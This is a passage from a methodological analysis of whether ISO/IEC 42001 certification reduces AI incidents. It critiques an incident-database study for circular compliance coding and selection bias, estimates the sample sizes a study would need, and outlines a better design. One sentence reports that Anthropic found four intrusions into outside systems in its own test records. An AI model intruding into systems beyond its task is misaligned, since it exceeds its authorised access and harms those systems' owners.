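- In 57.5%, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, though usually after the harm and under outside pressure.
- The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, and for 92.2% of these the public record was too thin to judge compliance.
- In 9.8%, the organisation appeared to fall short under at least two of the three frameworks.

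The result most relevant to certification is that organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and litigants revealed the other 456.

| | Detected internally (24) | Detected externally (456) |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| High or moderate alignment with NIST's framework | 95.8% | 58.1% |

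Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of better compliance and plausibly contributes to it directly. If it does contribute, that would count in favor of ISO/IEC 42001, since clause 9.1 requires monitoring.

#### Does the finding hold up?

The small number of internal cases is a lesser weakness. The 87.5% is 21 of 24 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 97%. Even the lower bound is far above 5.3%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

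Circularity is a much better explanation for the link between self-detection and higher compliance scores. The paper's coding rules list "Detection method + monitoring keywords" as evidence of compliance with Article 72, so an incident that the organisation detected itself started with a point in its favour. The compliance score was therefore partly a measure of self-detection.

The overlap is partial, because three of the internal cases didn't qualify and about 24 of the external ones did. But the NIST comparison suggests that it matters a lot. Monitoring is one of five provisions there, so detection should carry less weight, and the internal cases score 1.65 times as high as the external ones instead of 16.5 times. Mumtaz and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the pattern appears in "two independent frameworks". The frameworks are independent of each other, but both codings draw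 on signs of monitoring in the same news reports.

A fairer test would score monitoring without looking at how the incident came to light, and it needn't rely on keywords. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how organisations respond to incidents. Its two sets of labels for 300 cases agreed at 0.97 on whether there had been an investigation and 0.85 on incident reporting, where 1 is perfect agreement.

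The 24 internally detected incidents are also unrepresentative. A fault that a company finds and quietly fixes never enters the AIID. Internally detected incidents usually get into the database because the company disclosed them, and companies that do that are probably better run in other ways. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge both this selection bias and the small sample.

The 77.1% figure doesn't mean that 77.1% of the organisations broke the law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring don't start until December 2027, and the EU adopted the act only in 2024, so an American company whose chatbot went wrong in 2021 couldn't have been breaking it. The evidence also comes from incident reports, which are mostly news stories. A journalist writing about a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to describe the developer's monitoring system, so a company with an excellent system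 could still be counted in the 77.1%.

The same weakness affects the paper's most extreme figure, that 99.6% of incidents showed no evidence of a data-protection impact assessment. Companies rarely publish these assessments, and the paper's coding table has no entry for them.

Most importantly for certification, Mumtaz and colleagues didn't code whether an organisation followed ISO/IEC 42001 or held a certificate. Adding this would not make the comparison valid, because every organisation in the sample had an incident. Finding that 50 of the 480 incidents involved certified companies would be a bad result if those companies accounted for 2% of AI use and a very good one if they accounted for 40%. The sample contains no information about AI use or about companies without incidents.

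### How better recording can hide a fall in harm

Certification could reduce incidents and still make the numbers look worse. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a group of firms has 100 true incidents a year and records 30% of them. After certification, the true number falls to 80, but the firms now monitor more carefully and record 45%:

| | Before certification | After certification |
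|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share recorded | 30% | 45% |
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 36 |

Harm has fallen by 20%, but the number of recorded incidents has risen by 20%. A smaller change in recording would be enough to hide the benefit completely. If the share of incidents recorded rose from 30% to 37.5%, the firms would record 30 incidents in both years, and certification would seem to have had no effect.

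Recorded incidents could also fall while harm stayed the same, if lawyers responded to the new paperwork by telling staff to call fewer things "incidents".

The number of incidents a developer discloses depends on whether it looks for them. For example, Anthropic found and disclosed four intrusions into outside systems when it searched its own test records in 2026.

### How many incidents would a study need?

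Even if the recording problem were solved and the two groups of firms had equal amounts of use, their incident counts could still differ by chance. A study would need enough incidents to distinguish a 20% reduction from chance. That is roughly the effect that the American study of OHSAS 18001 found for workplace injuries and illnesses.

The calculation below is again an illustration. It uses the usual conventions: a 5% risk of a false alarm if certification has no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting the reduction if it is real. It also assumes that incidents happen independently. If the uncertified group has *n* incidents and the certified group has 0.8*n*, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is

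√(1 ÷ *n* + 1 ÷ 0.8*n*) = √(2.25 ÷ *n*)

The true difference on this scale is ln(1 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.223. Under the two conventions it has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which gives

*n* ≈ 2.8² × 2.25 ÷ 0.223² ≈ 355

The study would need about 630 incidents in total, with about 350 in the uncertified group and 280 in the certified one. To detect a 10% reduction, it would need more than 2,800.

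For comparison, Mumtaz and colleagues were left with 480 incidents worldwide over more than six years, most from before anyone held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Even if half of the 480 had come from certified firms, the study would have been too small to detect a 20% reduction reliably.

The incidents would not be independent either, because one bad update to a popular model can cause failures at a hundred companies at once. If each fault produced five reports on average, 350 reports would represent only 70 separate faults. The study would then need about five times as many reports, or would have to count faults instead.

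A small study that found no significant difference would be weak evidence that certification doesn't work. If a vendor counted 12 incidents at uncertified clients and 8 at certified ones, then announced a one-third reduction, it would have no better evidence that certification works.

### A study that could answer the question

A good study would begin with one kind of product and one kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking how many harmful events occur in a given period among a group exposed to a given risk. For CV screening, researchers could ask how many faults per million applications, in programs that read job applications in the EU, cause a group's selection rate to drop below a fixed ratio each year. The researchers would set one ratio for all firms. If each firm set its own, one that chose 0.65 would have fewer faults than one that chose 0.80 simply because its threshold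 was lower.

The study would then need four sets of data:

1. **Certification dates and scopes.** Certification bodies could supply these, as ten of them did for the American study of workplace safety. The researchers would also need the date on which each firm started preparing, because much of the improvement may come before the certificate.
2. **Mandatory incident reports.** Providers of hiring programs in the EU will have to report serious incidents from December 2027. Compulsory reports are better than news stories because the duty applies equally to famous and obscure firms.
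3. **Usage data.** The firms' own logs would show how many applications each program had read, month by month.
4. **An independent measure of harm.** Outsiders would run the same hidden set of test CVs through every program each quarter, and would search a random sample of logs for faults that the firm had not recorded.

The reports would take some effort to obtain. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports, so the researchers would have to negotiate with each national authority separately. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats reporters' anonymity as one of seven basic design choices. Complete anonymity would make this study impossible, because nobody could match reports to certificates. Authorities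 could instead replace each firm's name with a code and let a trusted office do the matching.

The fourth set of data deals with the recording problem. In the earlier illustration, a check of randomly chosen logs would show that firms recorded 30% of their faults before certification and 45% afterwards. The researchers could then divide the recorded faults by these shares to get the true totals, which are 100 before certification (30 / 0.30) and 80 afterwards (36 / 0.45).

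Because firms will get their certificates in different years, the study could use difference-in-differences to compare newly certified firms with firms that get a certificate later. Both groups want certification, so they are probably more alike than certified firms and firms that never apply. The comparison should leave out firms that already hold a certificate. If the benefits of certification grow over time, those firms will still be improving, and including them would make the study underestimate the effect of certification.

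This would still leave the question of why some firms apply earlier than others. A government or foundation could remove most of that doubt by offering to pay for certification at 200 firms and drawing lots to decide which half starts at once and which half waits two years. To detect an effect, the study would need about 350 faults in the waiting group over those two years, or 1.75 per firm per year. That rate is plausible for small faults in a hiring program but far too high for anything that kills people, so a study of this size couldn't show whether certification prevents rare disasters.

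The study would also be slow. Mandatory reporting starts in December 2027, and the researchers would want about two years of reports before the first firms were certified, to check whether the groups' trends already differed. Two more years of follow-up would take the study to the end of 2031, with results in 2032 at the earliest. Our firm couldn't take part as a newly certified firm because it already has its certificate and nobody collected the right data beforehand.

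The reports and the hidden tests might well give different results. If newly certified firms reported more faults but did better on the hidden CVs, certification would probably have improved both their honesty and their programs. Fewer reported faults with no improvement on the hidden CVs would more likely mean that the firms had learned which faults to leave out of their reports.
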